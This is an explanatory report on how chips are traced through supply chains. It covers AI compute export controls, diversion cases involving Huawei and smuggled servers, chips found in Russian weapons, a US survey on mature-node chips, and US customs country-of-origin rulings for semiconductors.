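# Tracing Chips Inside Finished Products: Customs Origin, Provenance Declarations and Location Checks for AI Compute

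## How a chip gets into a product, and who keeps records of it

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Cars, washing machines, laptops and data-centre servers all depend on chips, most of which pass through several companies and countries before anyone uses the finished product. Tracing a chip can mean finding out its provenance (who designed, fabricated and packaged it, and where) or where that individual chip is now. Governments mostly need provenance when they tax imports or refuse to buy from certain makers, and location when they restrict exports. The need for location has grown since August 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use in data centres to train and run AI models.

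A buyer can't reliably get either answer by looking at the outside of a server or a washing machine. Both answers depend on records, and no single company holds all of them.

### An AI chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia designed the H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, but owns none of the factories that make it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "fabless" strategy, in which outside suppliers fabricate the wafers (thin discs of silicon that hold the circuits) and do the assembly, packaging and testing. Nvidia's engineers deliver the design as a computer file. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes wafers to other companies' designs), then builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer.

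Foundries process wafers in batches, called lots. Each wafer carries a lot and wafer number near its edge, and the foundry records its work on the wafer under that number. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that each hold one complete circuit. An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, so a wafer 300 millimetres across yields only a few dozen. Once cut, a die no longer carries the wafer's number, and it can be matched to its wafer only through the manufacturers' databases or an identifier that they have written into the die itself.

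The die then goes into a package, the housing that connects it to a circuit board. Nvidia packages its AI chips using CoWoS, a technique that places the processor die beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base. TSMC makes the H100's processor die, but Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. One package therefore contains silicon from at least two manufacturers, so there is already more than one correct answer to who made the chip.

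Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. The board gets its own serial number at this stage, and the chip on it can also prove its identity electronically, using a secret key stored in the chip. A server builder installs the boards in a chassis, adds processors, networking and power supplies from other firms, and puts another serial number on the outside. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an overview of the industry's supply network, rates final assembly as much harder to trace than chip production because it involves so many components and takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. When the server reaches a data centre, the operator enters it in an inventory.

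### A cheap chip, from wafer to washing machine

The control board of a washing machine usually holds a microcontroller, a small self-contained processor that reads the buttons and sensors and switches the motor. Companies have little reason to publish the production history of such a cheap part, but *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024), a ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), gives an unusually full account of a comparable one. The ruling concerns a simple chip from 3PEAK, which sells such parts for uses including cars, medical devices and industrial equipment.

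3PEAK's engineers design the circuit in China. Foundries in Japan or Taiwan then make the circuits on wafers, a stage called front-end processing. A wafer from Japan holds 12,000 dies and one from Taiwan holds 36,000. The wafers then go to China for back-end processing, where contractors grind them thin, saw them into dies, attach each die to a metal frame, wire it, seal it in epoxy and test it. A microcontroller goes through much the same steps.

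With tens of thousands of dies on a wafer, keeping separate records for each would cost more than the part is worth. The chipmaker prints a part code and a lot code on the package if there is room, and otherwise on the label of the reel, which may hold several thousand chips. A lot code identifies only the batch. Some microcontrollers hold a unique number in memory, but an appliance maker has no routine reason to read it.

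CBP concluded that 3PEAK's chip originates in Japan or Taiwan, depending on which foundry made the wafer. Determining the origin of a particular chip therefore depends on records held by 3PEAK and its suppliers. CBP relied on the company's own description, with the standard condition that its officers may check it against the actual shipment.

From there, a distributor sells the reel to a firm that makes control boards. That firm sells finished boards to the appliance maker, which puts its own serial number on the machine. The appliance maker can normally tell which type of board is in which model. To trace the board back to the wafer, somebody would have to ask the board maker which reel it used, the distributor where the reel came from, and the chipmaker which foundry made the lot.

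| Stage | AI chip in a server | Microcontroller in an appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Foundry makes it to the designer's order. Lot and wafer number, in the foundry's production records. | Foundry or the chipmaker's own plant. Lot and wafer number, in the plant's records. |
| Package | Belongs to the designer. Package marking, plus an identity inside the die. Designer and packaging firm hold the record. | Belongs to the chipmaker. Part and lot code on the package or reel. Chipmaker and packaging firm hold the record. |
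| Circuit board | Belongs to the designer or server builder. Individual serial number, in the records of the designer and its contract manufacturer. | Belongs to the board maker. Usually a board type and batch, in the board maker's purchasing and production files. |
| Finished product | Server builder, then reseller or data centre. Chassis serial number, in the builder's sales records and the operator's inventory. | Appliance maker, then retailer and household. Appliance serial number, in the maker's warranty records. |

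### How AI chips are sold

An AI chip thus leaves the factory with far better identification than a microcontroller. What happens to the record afterwards depends on who buys the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes. Some end customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others buy through distributors (wholesalers) and resellers. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers themselves. The chain gets hard to follow at the resellers, which are numerous smaller firms all over the world.

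Nobody could work out from Nvidia's public accounts how many of its chips are in Taiwan, or in any other country. The company separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy from the direct ones. For the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that three direct customers brought in 21%, 17% and 16% of its $81.6 billion revenue. It can only estimate what each indirect customer bought, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It reports revenue by region according to where the direct customer has its headquarters. On that basis, $12.0 billion came from Taiwan, though Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. These figures are for investors, and Nvidia surely has shipping records that it does not publish.

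The foundry, further up the chain, knows less about where its chips end up. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), TSMC told investors in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using products that contain its chips.

Shipping generates a separate set of papers. A shipment of servers travels with a commercial invoice and a transport document, which is an air waybill for air freight or a bill of lading for sea and other freight. These papers name the parties and describe the contents. The receiving warehouse logs what arrives. For exports from the United States, the exporter or its freight agent must also file the shipment's details electronically. The filing is not public, but it is available to CBP, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency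 that administers export controls.

All of these documents describe movements. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings show the total a buyer has received over time, not what is in the buyer's racks today, and that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception they give is Data Center Validated End Users, a class of pre-approved data centres that must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. For other buyers, an official who wants to know where a server is now has to start from where it was last delivered, and either trust or check what has happened to it since.

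### Knowing the maker but not the place, and the reverse

A server's provenance can be clear even when its location is unknown, as a 2026 criminal case shows. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Nobody disputed who had made the machines. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that roughly half a billion dollars' worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025, while on paper they belonged to a company in Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers in the warehouse where that company was supposed to be storing the real ones, and used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and transfer them to the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm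 during an inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector who read the stickers would have found the right maker, model and serial numbers, even though the servers themselves were in China.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips have been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, added up the alleged cases and reached almost 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (the number of H100s with the same computing power) by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the compute that China is thought to have imported legally or produced itself. Some of the allegations may be false or overstated, and the total leaves out unreported cases.

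A chip's maker can be unclear even when its location is known. heise online's *Surprise* recounts that in 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, an accelerator card from the Chinese company Huawei, and sanded down its processor to examine it. Since 2020 US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence, and Huawei had lately relied on SMIC, a foundry in China. Yet Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), citing people familiar with the teardown, reports that TSMC had made the processor, an Ascend 910B. TSMC said it had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei denied having produced chips through TSMC after the rules changed, and said it had never launched the 910B.

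The teardown showed which factory made the chip, but not when it was made or who had ordered it, and Bloomberg could not establish how or when Huawei obtained it. By April 2025, Bloomberg Law was reporting that TSMC's silicon had reached Huawei through intermediaries. A later TechInsights teardown of the Ascend 910C found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Strom's *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*. Grinding down a chip also destroys it, so a laboratory can use the method on a few samples, but customs officers cannot use it to check a container.

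### Duties, export controls and purchasing bans

An import duty is a tax on goods as they enter a country. In the United States, CBP collects it, and the rate depends on the product's tariff heading (the numbered class under which customs records it) and its country of origin, the single country to which customs law assigns it. CBP decides origin once, at the border, by asking which processing step gave the article a new name, character or use. For 3PEAK, origin determined whether an extra 25% duty was due under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which applies to products of China on the relevant list but not to a chip from Japan or Taiwan.

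Export controls forbid sending certain goods to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a licence. BIS runs the American system for items with both civilian and military uses. According to Nvidia's reports to shareholders, the restrictions of August 2022 covered its A100 and H100 chips and any boards or systems, such as servers, that incorporate them. In October 2023 the government widened the list of chips and extended the licence requirement to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. An exporter therefore has to know both where the goods are going and who owns the customer. Foreign resellers are also liable, so the obligation continues after the first sale.

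In February 2026 the US government licensed the export of small quantities of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. Importing them for inspection makes them subject to a 25% tariff. In its report for the quarter to April, Nvidia said that it had so far earned nothing under the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

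Under a purchasing ban, a government tells its own agencies, and sometimes its contractors, not to buy products that contain parts from named companies. The main American example for chips is Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023, which from December 2027 restricts federal purchases of electronics containing semiconductors from three Chinese makers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The restriction applies wherever the finished product was assembled and whatever origin customs law assigns it, so the buyer needs to know who made the chips inside, including the cheap ones.

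### Why computing power is a point of control

Interest in tracing AI chips comes from compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to oversee how AI is developed and used. Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Unlike data or algorithms, these chips are physical things that an official can count, and their supply chain is narrow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a monitor would need to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues that monitoring production is feasible, since Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, though it acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Both arguments are strongest for chips still at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime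 for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours a registry of high-performance chips, concedes that manufacturers make millions of them a year, and that they are easy to carry and have many civilian uses.

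## Why manufacturers often cannot say where the chips in their products came from

Officials could count AI chips as they leave the few fabrication plants that make them. A company that wants to know which plants made the chips in a finished product has to work backwards through its suppliers. This often fails with cheap chips, because each successive buyer in the supply chain learns less about the factory.

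### Where the information gets lost

A manufacturer tracing its chips starts with the bill of materials, the list of parts that go into a product. The list gives each chip's brand and part number, which is usually all an engineer needs to order another that works the same way, but it doesn't normally name the foundry. According to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which is based on a survey of American industry, companies selling products that contain chips generally don't pass this information on. Many brands run no factories, so the brand may not identify the foundry, and often nothing visible on the chip does either.

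One part number can also cover chips from several factories, so a part's origin can change from one lot to the next. Chip companies like to have a second foundry in case the first raises its prices or runs out of capacity. The 3PEAK chip, for example, uses wafers from either Japan or Taiwan. BIS asked chip suppliers about the products they had made at Chinese foundries, and the suppliers said they also used other foundries for 41% of these chips.

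Many chips reach the product maker already inside other components. A car company buys a complete radio module or brake controller, and that supplier may have bought the circuit board from another firm. Each firm's bill of materials has the same gap. One company told BIS that its suppliers may consider detailed component information proprietary and refuse to share it. Suppliers have a commercial reason to refuse, since a customer who knows exactly what is in a module can work out what it cost or order the parts directly. The same company said that its own systems may have nowhere to record such details, and that it may not be the buyer on record when it buys through a distributor.

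Brokers make the trail harder to follow. An authorised distributor gets its stock from the chipmaker, whereas a broker trades in whatever is available, including other companies' surplus. A broker can fill one order with chips from several lots, and once the chips leave their original reels, the lot code on a label is weak evidence of their origin. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, reviewed its export compliance after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the company concluded that sales by brokers to distributors, and resale on the open market and on third-party websites, created significant risks of diversion, and it then prohibited them. The Irish Times (2026) describes traders in China, Taiwan and Turkey repeatedly buying and selling components on their way to Russia,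 which makes it extremely difficult for manufacturers and regulators to track them.

Even the marking on a chip may be false. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents diverted weapons, found counterfeit components in missiles and drones and confirmed this with the companies whose names were on them (Hayes, 2025, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*). Other chips have no readable marking. The director of a forensic institute in Kyiv described mechanically erased markings on chips in Shahed 136 drones and subtler laser erasure in Russian reconnaissance drones (UNN, *Mechanical and laser erasure*).

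A factory can also make more chips than the brand ordered, and the extra chips can carry the right marking but have no sales record. CEPA's *Western Chips Power Russia's War* cites unnamed Ukrainian experts who estimate that roughly 70% of the Western-branded parts in Russian drones are genuine and legally produced. They say the rest comes from unofficial channels, including over-production and counterfeits. CEPA doesn't explain how the experts arrived at the figure, so it is best taken as a rough guess.

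### What the Commerce Department's survey found

In January 2024 BIS surveyed companies about "mature-node" or legacy chips, and it published the results on 6 December 2024 (BIS, 2024). These chips are made with older manufacturing processes and go into products such as cars, appliances and medical devices. BIS counted a chip as Chinese if a company headquartered in China had fabricated the wafer in China.

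BIS received data from 97 companies that build chips into products. They work in aerospace and defence, cars, consumer products, industrial equipment, healthcare and technology, and have combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion. Their products contained an estimated $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of global chip sales in 2023. BIS calls its sample representative but doesn't state how many companies it asked, so readers can't calculate the response rate.

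Of these companies, 44% couldn't determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese foundries. Another 38% said their products did, and only 17% could say that theirs contained none.

The results are similar when measured by revenue. Products that contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese foundry made up 66% of the companies' revenue. For another 11%, the companies knew too little to estimate, and they could rule out such chips with high confidence for only 10%. Counting chips that foreign firms such as TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments make at their own plants in China raises the 66% to 84% and lowers the 10% to below 1%.

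Chips from Chinese foundries are in most products but make up a small part of each. BIS estimates that they account for 2.8% of the chips by number and 1.3% by value. The average car in the survey held over 1,700 chips, so at 2.8% it would contain nearly 50 from Chinese foundries. Brand names would not have helped anyone identify them, because American or European companies designed virtually all of the chips.

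BIS points out that companies gave similar estimates of the Chinese share however confident they were in their knowledge. Those with full confidence put it at 1.6% of chip value, those with fairly high confidence at 0.7%, and the less confident ones at 1.1%. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the companies don't know where their chips came from, and a company without records may guess a figure that sounds normal for its industry. Three large companies also accounted for 80% of the estimated Chinese chips, so the averages depend heavily on their records. The 44% result is more reliable, because a company is well placed to report that it doesn't know something.

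Defence suppliers' products relied less on chips from Chinese foundries on average, but BIS still expects most of them to contain at least one. Suppliers could identify the foundry for only 23% of the products they knew or expected to contain such a chip. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to comply with the federal purchasing ban, because the ban applies to particular companies and not to China as a whole.

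### An invented example: 300 chips on one board

Suppose a circuit board holds 300 chips and the supplier declares the foundry of each. The figures here are invented, and they assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one chip makes a mistake about another no more likely. If each declaration is right with probability 99%, the probability that the whole list is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

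0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a product has 300 chips and each chip's declaration has a 99% chance of being right, the whole list is right only about 5% of the time and contains three errors on average. If each declaration has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect list rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. For a 95% chance of a perfect list, the supplier could make only about one error in every 5,800 chips. For a car with 1,700 chips, 99.9% accuracy per chip would give a perfect list only about 18% of the time.

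Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A board usually has several copies of the same part, and a supplier who is wrong about one copy will probably be wrong about all of them. If the 300 chips consist of 60 part numbers with five copies each, and the supplier gets each part number either entirely right or entirely wrong, a supplier with 99% accuracy will produce a perfect list about 55% of the time. The list still has three wrong entries on average, but they come in groups of five.

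Three such errors in 300 would barely change an estimate of how many chips come from China. But if a company has to certify that its product contains nothing from a particular foundry, a single error would make the certificate false if it hid a chip from that foundry.

### What a teardown can establish

When records don't show where a chip came from, a laboratory can examine the chip itself. Technicians open the package, expose the die, and photograph and measure its layers under a microscope. Foundries build transistors, wiring and memory cells differently, so an analyst with enough known chips for comparison can often identify the manufacturing process and the company that runs it. TechInsights examined Huawei's original Ascend 910 processor this way and identified TSMC's N7+ process.

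The structure of a die is much better evidence of which foundry made a chip than the printed brand, because relabelling the chip does not change the die. Investigators still need sales records to learn who ordered the chip and how it travelled.

Prices for such analyses are hard to establish. TechInsights (2025), for example, released its first results on Huawei's later Ascend 910C to early-access subscribers and referred other readers to its sales team. The work requires specialised equipment and skilled people, and the owner loses the chip.

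Teardowns are hard to use routinely, mainly because each one shows the origin of only one chip. To check the board in the example above, a laboratory would have to open at least one chip for each of the 60 part numbers. Even then, the results would hold only for the lots on that board, because the next reel of the same part might come from another foundry. Teardowns therefore suit cases in which a single chip is important enough to justify the effort.

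### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Reports first credited Huawei's Ascend 910B to the Chinese foundry SMIC and its second-generation 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The chip therefore looked like evidence that China could produce advanced AI chips without Taiwan. TechInsights then took one apart and found a TSMC die inside. MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* concluded that the discovery raised doubts about how well export controls worked, but also suggested that they were having an effect, since Huawei still needed foreign silicon.

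According to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, sources told Reuters that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC informed the governments in Taipei and Washington and stopped shipments to Sophgo. Shortly before the Reuters report, Tom's Hardware had thought it impossible for an intermediary to do something similar, getting such a complex Huawei design past TSMC by presenting it as its own.

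TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reports that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, while unnamed industry sources claimed that Huawei had used firms like Sophgo as proxies to place its orders. The match between the order and the die is the strongest public evidence that Huawei used a proxy, but it became public through anonymous sources.

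If the account is right, TSMC, unlike an appliance maker, knew exactly which factory had made the dies and had the design files, but was wrong about whom it was making the dies for. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, so it should have had an earlier Huawei design to compare with the order. In January 2025, BIS (2025) introduced additional due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging firms that handle advanced chips.

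Estimates of the quantity vary. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the number at more than 2.9 million.

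These are counts of dies, and the newer Ascend 910C uses two dies per processor. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including those with dies from SMIC. Even if every processor had used two dies, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. By these figures, the TSMC dies could have been enough for both years' output, leaving aside any that failed during packaging.

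A stockpile of this size makes later teardowns harder to interpret. When analysts opened a 910C and again found TSMC silicon, TSMC could still have been supplying Huawei, or Huawei could have been using up old stock. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die was the same one analysts had examined in October 2024, not a more recently manufactured one. This fits the old-stock explanation, though TSMC has an obvious interest in it. The ambiguity may fade as the stock runs down. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, to depend much more heavily on SMIC.

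### Chips recovered from Russian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine face the same problem with far cheaper chips, and mostly have to rely on the markings printed on the outside. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues. *Silicon Lifeline* examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of which appeared to come from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

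CAR's later work found a lower American share. Hayes reports that a third of the components CAR documented in Russian missiles and drones up to April 2025 carried the marks of US-owned companies. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study counted only foreign components, while CAR also counted Russian ones, which made up about a third of the parts in the Russian missiles it documented. Both studies counted brands, so neither shows where the chips were made.

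To trace a component beyond its brand, CAR's investigators photograph its lot, batch or serial number and send the manufacturer a trace request, asking when it made the part and to whom it sold it. They compare the answers from different companies and check trade records for the buyers named. Spleeters (2024), CAR's deputy director of operations, told the US Senate that CAR had sent over a thousand such requests in two years and received more than 350 responses. He said that chip companies know little about where their chips go beyond one or two layers of distribution.

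The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked into how four American companies had handled requests of this sort, and found large differences.

| Company | Trace requests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 16 in November 2023, 7 in March 2024 | Answered within three to four months. Gave the manufacture date and, where available, the shipment date, distributor and intended end user. |
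| Intel | Total unclear, 31 answered | Took between 1 and 14 months, and six months or more in over two-thirds of cases. One reply pointed to the public list of distributors. |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 since August 2022 | Had apparently sent CAR no findings by 18 July 2024, though it had begun researching the requests. |
| Analog Devices | 20 | Had not engaged with CAR by March 2024. Contacted it in July 2024. |

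AMD's answers suggest that manufacturers could sometimes trace a chip but hadn't tried. But manufacturers also face real limits. The European maker of a signal relay that CAR found in a North Korean missile said it mass-produces the part without serial numbers, sells through many distributors and can't follow later sales, including those online. Other gaps come from decisions about what to record. Texas Instruments didn't appear to require customers who bought directly from its website to name an end user. When BIS asked about one such buyer, who seemed to be involved in diversion to Russia, the company could produce only the standard online certifications, which consisted of a ticked box confirming that the sale wasn't for military use. Spleeters recommended that manufacturers require their distributors to report whom they sell to.

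With enough answers, CAR could follow chips further than any single manufacturer. Hayes reports that traces across hundreds of component supply chains led to a handful of large distributors. In one case, CAR traced two components from North Korean missiles to the European company that had made them. The company had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers included three wholesalers in China. One of these wholesalers had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. The public trail ends with the wholesalers, and it is unknown how the parts got from there to a missile factory.

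Production dates were also informative where investigators could read them. In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023. This suggests that Russia had replaced many foreign parts in that missile, but it is only one example. Shahed-type drones still depended almost entirely on foreign components. The Kyiv Independent reports that investigators could date only two chips in the newer Geran-5, one to February 2024 and the other to September 2025, so neither came from pre-war stock.

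The dates also cast doubt on the popular story that Russia gets chips from household appliances. In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for parts, and CEPA has since repeated a version of the claim. Hayes reports that no evidence directly supports it. CAR found a voltage converter in a Shahed drone recovered on 22 April 2023. A company in China had made the converter in the second week of January, fourteen weeks earlier. That would be very little time for a part to go into an appliance, reach a buyer, be removed and end up in a drone, but it is enough for a shipment through a distributor.

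## How customs law decides which country a chip comes from

An importer has to declare a country of origin for a chip even when investigators would struggle to trace the chip's production. Customs law makes this possible by assigning the chip to a single country, even though its production may have run through five. American, Chinese and European officials don't always choose the same country for the same chip, and the American answer has changed since the 1990s.

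### The American test and its cases

Congress has never written a general definition of origin for imported goods, so the courts devised one. Under their test, substantial transformation, an article originates in the last country where processing gave it a new name, character or use. Monika Brenner's *Navigating Rules of Origin in the New Trade Environment* traces this wording to a 1908 Supreme Court decision about corks for beer bottles. Brenner later signed the 3PEAK ruling for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), though her paper doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's views. CBP uses the test for the Section 301 duties on Chinese goods, for the country-of-origin mark on most imports, and for government purchasing.

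U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) usually cites *Texas Instruments v. United States* (1982) for the substantial transformation test. In the 3PEAK ruling, CBP quotes that court's description of substantial transformation as a "mixed question of technology and customs law". An official therefore has to work out what a process does to a product before applying the law.

*National Hand Tool* (1992) concerned tool parts that a factory in Taiwan had forged into their final shape. The importer then heat-treated, electroplated and assembled them in the United States. The court decided that they still came from Taiwan. The forging was more complicated than the later work, the parts kept their names (a "G-head" was still called a "G-head" in the finished tool), and their use was already known when they arrived. The court added that a use fixed in advance doesn't rule out a transformation, because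 the decision depends on all the evidence.

Later decisions gave that intended use more weight. In *Energizer Battery* (2016), the Court of International Trade considered a flashlight assembled in the United States from about 50 components, all but two of them Chinese. The court found no transformation, since assembly hadn't altered the shape or material of any part and each part already had a "predetermined end-use" in the flashlight. It also criticised CBP for relying on a product's "essential character", which it didn't consider an established part of the test. According to KPMG (2023), CBP tended after *Energizer* to treat a predetermined use as ruling out a transformation.

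Almost every component is made for some purpose, so this reasoning could mean that assembly never changes a product's origin. Another judge of the same court raised that objection in *Cyber Power*, a dispute over five backup power supplies and a surge protector assembled in the Philippines, mostly from Chinese parts. Abad and Hok (2023), trade advisers at KPMG, explain that the court refused to treat predetermined use as decisive, to go through the components one by one, or to look only at the most important one. After a trial in 2023, it ruled that one of the six devices was a product of the Philippines. The other five remained Chinese because the company hadn't proved enough about how it made them.

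Abad and Hok see the opposite weakness in the court's approach. A single part can rarely do the job of the finished product, so comparing the two may always reveal a new use. The one device that passed also had its main circuit board made in the Philippines, so the court never had to decide whether final assembly alone would have been enough. The court left CBP a good deal of discretion over products made in several countries, including chips.

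### How the rule for chips moved from packaging to the wafer

In a 1980 decision, C.S.D. 80-227, US customs officials concluded that a chip came from the country where it was assembled. Assembly workers attached the die and its wires, encapsulated them, and tested and marked the chip. The officials reasoned that the silicon had "no functional use" before this work. They did not record how the wafers had been processed.

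Officials followed that decision for many years. In *19 U.S.C. 1304; semiconductor devices* (1998), an importer made wafers in the United States and had the chips assembled in several Asian countries. US customs decided that each chip came from the country where it was assembled. Trade articles that still say packaging decides a chip's origin are repeating this older position.

CBP reached a different result in *Country of origin of transistors* (2020). The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) bought blank silicon carbide wafers in the United States, built transistors on them in Italy and had them packaged in China. ST had declared the transistors as Chinese, but a review of its production convinced it that they were Italian.

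ST supported its claim that the transistors came from Italy by comparing the work done there with the work done in China. The work in Italy took 11 weeks, including nine weeks of fabrication that involved 146 skilled employees. Packaging and testing in China took about four days and accounted for 12% of the finished product's value. Electrical tests before and after packaging showed no change in performance, and some customers bought similar transistors unpackaged. CBP agreed that the transistors came from Italy, so the Section 301 duties didn't apply. It compared packaging to putting a working stereo into a wooden cabinet, which a court had held in 1997 did not change the stereo's origin.

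CBP presents the old and new results as a consistent policy. In the 3PEAK ruling, it explains that origin has always depended on the step that makes the circuit functional, which was assembly for the older technology and is wafer processing for newer chips.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The American wafers in the 1998 case also had circuits on them, and officials assigned origin to the country of assembly without asking whether those circuits already worked. CBP concedes that many of its older rulings contain very little about wafer processing. "Functional" is also ambiguous. A finished die responds correctly when a test probe touches its contacts, but it is useless in a product until someone connects it to a circuit board. Officials in 1980 had the connected chip in mind, whereas CBP now looks at the circuit on the wafer.

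Brenner reports that importers accused CBP of applying the test more strictly because of the Section 301 duties. She replies that *Energizer* was decided before those duties existed. The newer approach helps importers of chips packaged in China, as ST found, but hurts those who buy wafers processed there. By the same reasoning, packaging the dies in Malaysia would not change the chips' Chinese origin.

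### The 3PEAK ruling, step by step

CBP describes 3PEAK's design work in China but gives it no weight in its analysis. One likely reason is that the test compares a physical article before and after processing, and no such article exists at the design stage.

The foundry in Japan or Taiwan then deposits thin films on the wafer, prints and etches the circuit pattern, implants impurities that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, and adds metal wiring. 3PEAK told CBP that every die on the wafer is fully functional at this point and that its end use is already set. CBP accepted that these steps establish the chip's character and use.

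The back-end work in China involves many operations, but CBP described them as "minor processing" of a product whose identity already existed. It relied on *Energizer* for the point about predetermined use. Since packaging didn't transform the chip again, the last substantial transformation took place in Japan or Taiwan.

CBP didn't mention *Cyber Power*, although the trial decision had come out the year before. It also relied partly on the chip's "essential character", a phrase the *Energizer* court had criticised. For an ordinary chip, a different approach would probably give the same result, because wafer processing is much longer and more complex than packaging. The approach matters more when the work is less clearly divided between countries.

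In *The country of origin of micro controller integrated circuits* (2025), CBP decided that a microcontroller from the Taiwanese company Nuvoton comes from Singapore, where a plant makes its circuits, even though other production steps happen elsewhere. The blank wafers may come from several countries, including Japan and the United States. After the Singapore plant makes the circuits, the chips go to Japan for testing, to China for packaging and to South Korea, where workers load the firmware (the chip's built-in software). CBP similarly decided in *The country of origin of integrated circuits* (2025) that a controller for LED backlights came from South Korea, where the wafers were processed, even though it was packaged in China.

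The reasoning is harder to apply when the circuits are built in two countries. CBP's *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025) concerns a chip from Analog Devices. A plant in Singapore builds most of the circuit, including metal wiring. A plant in Taiwan then adds a redistribution layer, copper lines that carry the connections to new positions, and attaches solder bumps. Workers in the Philippines test, thin and cut the wafers. CBP named Taiwan as the country of origin because the wafers left Singapore without some essential circuitry and the work in Taiwan completed the electrical connections.

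In another case, wafers processed in the United States went to Taiwan for grinding, metallisation and testing, and then to China for packaging. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled that the country of origin was still the United States, because the transistor circuitry was already complete. 3PEAK's contractors in China also add copper bumps, and CBP treated that step as part of the minor processing.

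These results are consistent if origin depends on which connections were still missing when the wafer crossed the border. But CBP usually learns this from the company that requested the ruling, and engineers could reasonably disagree about when a circuit is complete.

### Packages with several dies

Deciding a package's origin becomes difficult when its dies come from different countries. ST's package held two transistors, but both came from Italy, so this problem didn't arise.

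AMD, which designs processors for computers and servers, asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) about the country of origin of its Ryzen and EPYC chips. CBP's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) describes two main kinds of die in each package. One contains the processor cores, and the other, the I/O die, handles memory, power management and external communication. Fabrication plants in the United States or Taiwan make the dies, and factories in China, Malaysia or Taiwan connect and package them.

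CBP concluded that the finished processor comes from the United States or Taiwan, depending on where the wafer processing takes place. This test identifies a single country if all the dies come from the same one, but the ruling doesn't cover a package with processor cores from the United States and an I/O die from Taiwan.

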